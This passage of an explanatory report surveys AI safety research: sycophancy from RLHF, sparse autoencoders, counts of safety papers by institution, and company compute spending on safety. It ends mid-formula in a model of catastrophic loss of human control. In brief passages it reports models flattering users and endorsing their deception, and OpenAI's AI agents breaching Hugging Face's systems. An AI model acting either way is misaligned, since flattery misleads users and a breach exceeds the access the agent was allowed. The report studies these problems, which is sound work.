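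*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that flattery is built into any training on positive preferences and that no amount of extra data can remove it. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the problem is at least a matter of degree, since one mixture of rewards produced much more flattery than another. According to the same OpenAI post, as quoted by Willison (2025), the company still trains a model on ideal responses before applying reinforcement learning, but human comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward.

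*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was still widespread in the eleven leading models it tested. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or to repair the relationship. The researchers did not isolate the effect of RLHF, so they could not tell how much of the flattery it caused.

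Participants also trusted the flattering answers more and were more likely to say they would return to the model, according to Stanford (2026), where several of the researchers work. A company that removes flattery may therefore lose customers to one that does not. Access to millions of users gives a laboratory excellent data about what people like, but also a financial reason to flatter them.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

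RLHF changes what a model does without showing how it works. Interpretability researchers want to understand the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

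A possible reason is superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small artificial networks can learn to represent concepts this way.

Sparse dictionary learning is meant to undo the mixing by finding a large set of patterns, called features, such that adding a few of them together reproduces the activations at any moment. The activations for a sentence about a French court might be 3 times a "French" feature plus 1 times a "legal language" feature, with thousands of other features at zero. The mathematics is much older than language models, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to study vision in the 1990s.

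To find the features, researchers train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. Its loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part is large if the features reproduce the activations badly. The second is the total strength of the features in use, multiplied by α. Suppose α is 0.1. If the description with the two features above has a total strength of 4 and an error of 0.5, its loss is 0.9. A more exact description might use 20 features with a total strength of 9 and have an error of only 0.1, for a loss of 1.0. Training therefore favours the shorter description, even though it is less accurate. No one specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. People, or another language model, work out afterwards what each feature means by reading the passages that activate it.

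### The same method inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition suggested dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with the problem. Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who did not work at Anthropic, soon tried sparse autoencoders and published an interim report. Bricken and colleagues say that Sharkey's group deserves credit for focusing on this approach while Anthropic was still exploring several. Anthropic spent a lot of time trying to build models without superposition, but the neurons in those models still responded to unrelated things.

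Another group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, followed up Sharkey's results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published in September 2023. They belonged to small organisations such as EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, and Apollo Research. They studied two of EleutherAI's models, with 70 million and 410 million weights.

The group needed a way to judge thousands of features without reading every passage themselves. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and write a description of it, then tested how well a model could use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. On average, the features scored better than single neurons or the patterns that older statistical methods find, but the advantage shrank in later layers of the model and almost disappeared in the last. Scores also varied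 widely between features. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as responding to actions scored −0.11, so its description was useless.

They also tested whether the features affected what the model wrote. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict that the snack goes to Bob. The researchers moved its prediction towards Vanessa by changing its internal features to match those for a sentence about Vanessa, and they needed to change fewer features than with an older method.

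Anthropic published its own study on 4 October 2023. It examined a much simpler model, with a single layer and 512 neurons in the part studied, but in far more detail. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, whereas Cunningham's group had used about 7 million in its experiment with Alice and Bob. The largest of Anthropic's autoencoders had 131,072 features. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for the same features in it. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Many of the features were therefore not accidents of one training run.

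Anthropic's counterfactual contribution to the basic method was therefore small. Outsiders had started using sparse autoencoders earlier and published a full paper first. Anthropic deserves more credit for defining the problem, because its work on superposition prompted the outside research. Cunningham's group also relied on corporate help. OpenAI had invented the scoring procedure and gave the group credits to use its models, and the computing time was donated too.

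### Thirty-four million features

After 2023, the main uncertainty was whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The paper's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active for each roughly word-length piece of text. About 65 percent of the features never became active in a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

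One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Others responded to deception, flattery, bioweapons and security flaws in computer code. Changing the strength of some features also changed what the model did. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into a feature for lying, since a model needs to represent lies to understand a novel, whether or not it lies to its users.

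Only Anthropic could have done this experiment, because nobody else had Sonnet's activations. The company did not publish the model's size, and it left the units off some graphs for safety and competitive reasons. But the finding that the method works on large models did not depend on Sonnet. Another company could have tried it on its own model, and Google DeepMind was already working on the method. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented a better design from DeepMind in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

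By then Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the outside group's paper, was working at Anthropic, where he helped write the study of Sonnet. Anthropic gave him access to a much larger model. But if he would otherwise have continued the research elsewhere, the loss of that work reduces Anthropic's counterfactual contribution.

### Disappointing results on practical tasks

A feature can be easy to describe without being useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical safety task, detecting users who want a chatbot to do something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. A probe multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags harmful intent if the total is high enough.

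The researchers used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on nearly as many from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request to write a harmful sentence in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One combining about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information about harmful intent.

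The features did help the team notice irrelevant differences between harmful and harmless prompts in their data, such as how the text ended. This advantage may not be unique to sparse autoencoders, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could do similar things, including spotting poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they had hoped the autoencoders would do better, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good method to compare with.

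The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team did not abandon autoencoders, which Smith and colleagues thought could still help researchers explore a strange failure when nobody knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, an autoencoder might reveal a concept that no one had thought to label.

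Research in 2026 raised doubts about whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are the ones that models really use. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in its activations. That figure alone is therefore weak evidence that they found Sonnet's own concepts, although real activations may differ from the artificial data.

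Sparse autoencoders remain popular as a research tool. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites recent attempts to use them to filter training data, make models refuse harmful requests and remove knowledge from models. Few of these projects need a frontier developer's resources. The most damaging test of the method didn't need them either. It was run by Korznikov and colleagues, who work at a Russian university and several small institutes.

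### What corporate scale added

Data made the biggest difference to RLHF. OpenAI's customers supplied realistic requests, and paid contractors judged the answers. Sparse dictionary learning needs no human labels, and Cunningham's group could get its data by running a small model on public text. Anthropic had more data, and its researchers found that more data made the features easier to interpret.

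InstructGPT and the study of Claude 3 Sonnet both required owning a large model, but their results differed in value. InstructGPT showed that an existing idea worked on a product people wanted, which gave other companies good reason to copy it. The Sonnet study showed that researchers could extract millions of features from a commercial model, but not whether those features would help make the model safer. Results on that question have so far been disappointing.

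Learning from human comparisons and sparse autoencoders both worked on small problems, but they needed years of engineering before they worked on large models. The companies contributed more to that engineering than to the original ideas. University researchers had already proposed learning from human comparisons, and researchers outside the companies were the first to focus on sparse autoencoders, although Anthropic had drawn attention to superposition.

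Without the companies, RLHF for large language models would probably have come later, perhaps by years, because the university groups had neither the models nor the customers. Sparse autoencoders would have been delayed much less once Anthropic had described the problem. DeepMind's largest contribution to sparse autoencoder research may have been publishing a negative result after investing heavily in the technique, because this gave other laboratories a reason to work on something else.

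## How much published safety research comes from large laboratories?

RLHF and sparse autoencoders are only two lines of research, so they aren't enough to measure large laboratories' share of the field's work. Several researchers have estimated that share by counting papers, with widely different results. Three frontier developers had authors on at most about 10 percent of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Under a much broader definition of safety, the ten most productive companies had authors on about 3 percent of articles worldwide. In a comparison of five companies with six American universities, the companies accounted for about a third of the safety papers.

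All three results can be correct, because the counts cover different papers, define safety differently and credit organisations by different rules. The table sets out these differences, and its last column describes the newest figures from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), in *AI safety*.

| | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Strauss and colleagues | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
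| Sample | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | English-language AI articles worldwide, 2019–2024 |
| What counts as safety | Misalignment and the risks of advanced AI | Any work to find or reduce harm or improve reliability, including work on bias and privacy | Making AI work as intended with few harmful side effects |
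| How papers were sorted | Language model | Keywords, then a language model | Classifier trained with keyword rules |
| Who gets credit | The leading organisation, or every organisation with an author | Every organisation with an author, or each one's share of the authors | Every organisation with an author |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | 1,178 | About 56,000 |

### Who gets credit for a joint paper?

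*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper by its title and abstract, and the model classified 4.2 percent as safety papers. A program then searched the full texts of these papers for organisations on a prepared list. The model checked whether each organisation employed an author, was thanked or was only mentioned.

If only the organisation that led a paper gets credit, MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, has the most papers, with 48. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. If every organisation with an author on a paper gets credit, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. DeepMind's share is 1.8 percent by the first count and 4.6 percent by the second. The three companies' totals in the second count add up to 232, or 10 percent of the papers, but their combined share is lower if some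 papers have authors from more than one of them.

The ranking by leading organisation uses a stricter rule for companies than for anyone else. A company gets credit only if its own researchers lead the paper, while MATS gets credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The model also applied the rule loosely to Mila, so some of Mila's 46 papers are ones that its members only co-wrote or supervised. DeepMind might well come first if the same rule applied to it, MATS and Mila.

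Strauss and colleagues mostly use fractional authorship, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' employers. Suppose a paper has ten authors, three at DeepMind and seven at Stanford, and other papers cite it 200 times. Fractional authorship gives DeepMind 0.3 of a paper and 60 citations. Crediting only the leading organisation would give DeepMind nothing if a Stanford researcher led the work, while crediting every organisation with an author would give it a whole paper and all 200 citations. Fractional authorship is a reasonable compromise, but it gives the person who designed the study no more credit than someone who ran one test.

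Before this adjustment, the five companies had 383 safety papers and the six universities had 795. Afterwards the companies had 255 and the universities 438, which raises the companies' share of the total from 33 to 37 percent. Their share rises because their employees made up, on average, about two thirds of the authors on their safety papers, compared with about 55 percent for the universities.

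The companies' published research leaned slightly more towards safety than the universities' did. The study lists 383 corporate safety papers beside 2,157 corporate papers on generative AI, and 795 university safety papers beside 6,104 university papers on generative AI. The two larger figures seem to exclude the safety papers, because the study's stated total of 9,439 is the sum of all four numbers. On that reading, safety papers made up 15 percent of the companies' research and 12 percent of the universities', close to the 16 and 12 percent that Strauss and colleagues give after adjusting for authorship. If the larger figures included the safety papers, the shares would be 18 and 13 percent.

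### How the definition changes the ranking

ETO's figures, which it calls estimates, include far more kinds of research. *How we define AI safety* lists robustness, explainability, bias and the testing of deployed systems alongside alignment. The definition usually leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote simple rules for recognising safety research, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set to sort the rest.

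Universities dominate this count. Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles and Tsinghua University 588, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, with 494. Google is seventh with 363, about 0.6 percent of all the articles. Microsoft has 326 and IBM 241.

The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The definition used for this count covers any AI system working safely in the real world, so a company that makes driver-assistance systems can publish a great deal of safety research without studying chatbots. Frontier developers have a larger share of the conference count partly because its safety class excludes most work of this kind.

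Google's rank has also changed considerably between editions. Universities produced the most articles in ETO's first edition, which covered 2017 to 2022. Google came first in the next edition, for 2018 to 2023, and then fell to seventh. The drop may not mean that Google published less, because ETO had meanwhile begun using more accurate records of authors' employers, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

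A definition can also depend on why researchers did the work. One of the compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early list of research on the safety of transformative AI, called some papers by the researcher Dan Hendrycks borderline. The compiler considered the work good but thought someone would have done it even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Applied consistently, this counterfactual test would exclude much of the research that defence agencies and companies fund for military or commercial reasons, even when the results are useful for safety.

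### Most of the growth is elsewhere

The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Safety papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent of all accepted papers. If the large laboratories had driven this growth, their share of the safety papers should have held steady or increased.

However, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available had a link to any of the safety organisations or funders on its list, which includes the frontier developers. That is 16 percent, compared with about a third of the papers from earlier years. The listed organisations published more than before, but other researchers' output grew much faster.

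The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent. A bigger uncertainty is that some of the other 804 papers may come from large companies that are not on the list, which covers organisations with a known interest in safety.

This growth weakens the argument from resources, because many researchers outside the best-known laboratories proved able and willing to do safety research. It does not show that the large laboratories were unimportant, since many of the newcomers study methods that companies developed or made famous, such as RLHF.

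### Do citations measure value?

Companies have a much larger share of citations than of papers. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' generative AI papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. The companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

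Even among papers on similar topics, the odds of being in the most-cited 1 percent were about 4.5 times as high for corporate papers as for university papers.

A few famous papers can greatly affect these citation totals. The data exclude the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research from about 17,700 to 30,700.

The InstructGPT paper also shows why citations are hard to interpret. Many researchers cite it because they build on its method, but others cite it because it describes the training behind a well-known product, or because only OpenAI could have run the experiment on GPT-3 at the time. The earlier university work on learning from human comparisons was arguably more original. Strauss and colleagues similarly say in a note that citations do not account for originality and that universities often establish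 the basic ideas that companies later develop.

Only a few companies have a citation advantage in safety research, and most of them also build widely used models. A company's size alone does not bring citations. In ETO's data, Google's safety articles average about 200 citations each, but Microsoft's average 100, only slightly more than Carnegie Mellon's 90. IBM's average 45, below the American average of 48.

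### What companies list as their research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) instead uses the publication lists on companies' own websites. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A Google language model estimated, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then estimated how the safety share of each company's output had changed over time.

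Safety's share of published research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised the study's author because Anthropic has a reputation as the company most concerned with safety. The author suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. The study also seems to have missed a lot of safety research that Anthropic posts on a separate website for its alignment work.

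The three lists also differ in what they include. DeepMind's is an index of papers, many of them on scientific applications, while the other two contain posts that the companies chose to feature on their blogs. Each entry counts once, whether it is a short announcement or a two-year study.

Companies are more willing to publish safety research than research that makes their best models more capable, so even a complete list of their publications would not show how they divide their effort. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects and 400 capability projects in a year, then publishes 60 of each. Safety makes up half of its publications but a fifth of its projects. The same problem affects comparisons between companies and universities, because universities have much less reason to keep their capability research private.

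### Who works with whom?

Joint papers can show whether large laboratories work closely with the rest of the field. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against expert reading lists.

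The link between two institutions grows stronger as more of their people work on the same paper. If institution A has a authors on a paper and institution B has b, the paper adds the following amount to their link:

strength = ln(1 + a × b)

A ten-author paper adds ln 26, or about 3.3, if five authors come from each institution, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if nine come from A and one from B. The students then measured how central each institution was. An institution scores highly if it has strong links to others that also score highly.

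Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the sample, but they ranked well below leading universities on centrality. The students concluded that the companies' research is fairly insular. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than 10 percent of all authors, but more than 60 percent of the top quarter ranked by how often they linked otherwise separate researchers. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career, so a company can influence the field through people who leave it as well as through joint papers.

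DeepMind looks less insular in the conference data, where other organisations led 65 of the 107 papers with a DeepMind author. The difference may arise because a list of landmark papers favours large projects that companies run on their own models, while the conference papers include many smaller projects on which a company's researcher advised or helped.

Some readers of the co-authorship study objected that 200 papers is a small sample, given that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. Readers also argued that much safety research comes from training programmes that borrow mentors from other institutions, which might partly explain why universities look so central. The students agreed that they needed to check this, and added that participants might list the university where they are studying. They also planned to compare their results with a larger sample.

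### Counts for China

Counts based on English-language sources and American institutions cover little of the research done in China, where the government and universities play a larger part. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. It identified 11 key research groups that had written many of these papers.

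Concordia AI's 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key groups had risen to 28, including 20 at universities. Single months can be unusual, for example because of conference deadlines, but an increase from 15 to 57 is probably too large to explain that way.

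The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one in ten of the papers. That is roughly twice DeepMind's share of the conference papers when every organisation with an author gets credit, though the samples are too different for a close comparison. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also has many papers in ETO's much broader count. Both institutions employ their own researchers, so their work appears under their own names, unlike most research funded by DARPA and IARPA.

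### Research that the counts miss

A lot of safety research never reaches a major conference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* explains that no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety and that new work often appears first in preprints and blog posts. The study therefore took 1,397 of the 1,780 papers in its collection from lists of selected organisations and individual researchers, and it still left out blog posts.

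The conference count leaves out both of Anthropic's best-known studies of sparse autoencoders because the company published them on its own website. The 2017 paper that tested human feedback on Atari games appeared too early to be included. Only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers are about AI control, although the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations work on it. The count also leaves out the institute's reports on named models. These gaps probably lower the figures for companies and government institutes more than for universities, whose researchers need conference papers to advance their careers.

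Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which includes work outside conferences, lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. These are selected examples, not full totals. Anthropic has the most outputs on this list, but DeepMind has twice as many conference papers.

Selecting papers by hand also causes errors. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted company papers in 2024 using a language model, and its researchers corrected the categories themselves. A reader still thought they had missed some of DeepMind's interpretability papers.

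Secret research is harder to allow for. ETO's *Documentation* says that military and commercial research may never be published, and that there is no way to know how much of it exists or how it would change the figures. This gap matters most for the richest organisations, because they include intelligence agencies and frontier developers. A low count for such an organisation could mean that it does little safety research or that it publishes little of what it does.

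None of the counts measures quality directly. The conference study scored each paper on how central safety was to it, but not on how much it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. The study found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it. A paper showing that a popular safety method does not work could be worth more than dozens that make small improvements to the method.

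These figures also largely omit government funding for university papers. The conference study names Open Philanthropy as the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, with 120 papers, but gives no comparable figure for any government agency. ETO and Strauss and colleagues credit papers only to the authors' employers, so their figures don't show which work was funded by DARPA, Britain's Alignment Project or other funders.

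## How much money and computing power do companies give to safety?

Counts of papers cover only what companies choose to publish. Budgets and computing records would also cover unpublished research, but companies rarely release them. The best figure available in late 2026 is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety during one week in mid-July. No frontier developer appears to have published an audited figure for its spending on safety.

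### What companies disclose

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12 percent in the same week, though some work may fall into both categories. Anthropic proposed publishing such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 6 percent figure is the company's own claim for now, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

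Anthropic tracks computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model does, so Anthropic warned that safety's share of computing does not represent all its safety work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company could have 15 percent of its researchers working on safety and still use only 6 percent of its research computing for it.

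Companies that sell shares to the public have to reveal more about their finances. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it can still change. An auditor must check the annual accounts in such a filing, but American accounting rules require only a total for research and development, with no separate line for safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated from Anthropic's disclosures that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of its computing spending (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The rest includes capability research, safety research and the company's own use of its models.

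Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing. The contracts run for years, so the total cannot be compared with one year's safety budget. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, but this is a judgement about the filing's wording and does not show how much the company spends.

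Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI (You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If research and development took between half and three quarters of that, and the week in July was typical, safety computing cost roughly $300 million to $450 million that quarter. That would be about as much as DARPA planned to spend on all its core AI research in fiscal 2025. The estimate leaves out salaries, and any of its three inputs could be far off.

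Other companies have published less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing when they listed in Hong Kong. Only the first row of the table is about safety.

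| Company and period | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Safety took about 6% of research computing | Company's own estimate |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion on all computing and infrastructure | Published by You |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion on research computing | Outside estimate, Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million on research computing | Listing documents |
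| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million on research computing | Listing documents |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known scorecard of company safety, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but none of these is a safety budget, a number of safety staff or a share of computing power. Two indicators cover companies' technical safety research and their support for outside researchers, so a company can earn credit for this work without revealing how much it spent. The index does suggest that at least one rich company, Elon Musk's xAI, invests very little in safety, as it reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

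### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI made the most famous commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to four years of research on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It created a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to do this research.

The promise was therefore a share of a fixed amount, not of whatever OpenAI would own later. The company's computing spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to You. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of the new total. The wording also left open how quickly the team would get its share.

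The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

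Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. The new commitment sounded larger because it no longer mentioned the 2023 amount, but it also allowed OpenAI to count safety work by any team, possibly including filters and tests that its products needed anyway.

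OpenAI does not appear to have published records showing whether it kept either version of its promise. A small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise, which ran until July 2027. But if Fortune's sources were right, the team had trouble getting computing power when it asked for it, so a public commitment by one of the richest AI companies did not guarantee the resources.

In September 2024 OpenAI set up another team with a similar name, Mission Alignment, but its main job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had six or seven members, and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become the company's chief futurist. The team was small and was not a technical research group, so its closure is weak evidence about how much computing power OpenAI gives to safety.

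### What counts as safety computing?

Even a company that opened all its records would have to decide which experiments count as safety research. Training a chatbot to admit when it is unsure makes it less likely to mislead a doctor, but it also improves the product. RLHF also serves both purposes. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the line between safety and capabilities work is too blurry for any rule to reliably predict whether an activity will end up improving capabilities.

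In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. In their example disclosure, 64 percent of a company's computing power goes to capability research, 4 percent to research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse. The remaining 28 percent serves customers or stands idle.

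Suppose 5 of the 64 points went to training the chatbot to admit uncertainty. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the company gives at most 4 percent of its computing to safety research. If the company instead counts every experiment that has a safety purpose, the figure is 9 percent, although its use of computing has not changed. Adding the misuse classifiers would raise the figure to 13 percent. The percentage also depends on the total used, since 4 percent of all the computing is about 6 percent of the computing used for research.

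Dean and Larsen's rule suits their aim of slowing the development of more capable AI. Westover and Sheffield share that aim, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company disguise capability research as safety. A rule with that bias will tend to understate how much safety research a company does, while a company describing its own record has an incentive to overstate it. Two companies' percentages are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule. Altman's version of the 20 percent promise came with no published rule.

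### How philanthropic money compares

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has no audited total either. The field's largest known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

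On the rough estimate above, Anthropic's safety computing for one quarter cost 8 to 12 times as much as that grant, which also has to cover salaries and offices. Redwood can choose projects that no company would want to pay for. Still, a single grant of this size could not buy a nonprofit as much computing as a frontier developer's safety researchers already have.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public. This projection covers giving to all causes, so only part of the money would go to AI safety, and none of it should be counted in a total for 2026.

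Adding company and philanthropic spending together can also count the same money twice. OpenAI's gift to Britain's Alignment Project, for example, belongs in OpenAI's total or the fund's, but not both. Donations by people who became rich from Anthropic shares are not company spending, because the donors decide where the money goes, but the donations would shrink if the company's value fell. Stan points out that much of the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on those companies' share prices.

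A low philanthropic total can reflect a shortage of grantmaking staff and strong projects rather than donors' unwillingness to give more. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had too few staff able to assess proposals and had trouble hiring more. When it looked for good opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. It tried to attract more with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 appeal that emphasised the danger of AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Companies have an easier task in one respect, because they can move their existing researchers onto safety work without waiting for applications.

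### Should companies have to meet a minimum?

Because voluntary promises are hard to rely on, several people have proposed that companies give a fixed share of their resources to safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to more than quintuple the 6 percent of its computing that goes to safety. The comparison is loose, since the proposal covers whole budgets and includes ethical use.

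The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, proposed a package of rules in 2026. According to Gan, the rules would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers and to transparent safety research, limit which models they may use for research, and cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. The transparency requirement would help outsiders judge whether the work was really safety research. The minimum for customers would stop companies from using all their remaining computing power to develop more capable models.

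Dean and Larsen's plan instead limits capability research. In their example, capability research's share falls from 66 to 20 percent once they include customer data that the company trains on, while the share serving customers rises to 51 percent. The other 29 percent could go to safety research, but the limit doesn't guarantee that.

A minimum would not guarantee good research either. A company that had to triple its safety computing within a month might run the same tests on more models or rename old projects. Favaloro's experience suggests that a shortage of good projects can hold back a funder with money to spend. A company would face the same shortage if the required share rose faster than its researchers could find worthwhile experiments.

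### A model of who should pay

More computing power for safety has to come from other uses. Gan uses a mathematical model of one company to ask whether a regulator should take it from serving customers or from capability research. The model covers 18 months, during which AI goes from being able to automate programming to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

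If the computing power for safety comes from the share that serves customers, new models arrive on schedule but people get less use out of them. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so halving the research share postpones the end of the period by only about four months. A delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means the world is exposed to existing models for longer.

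The model's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, its danger is

monthly danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

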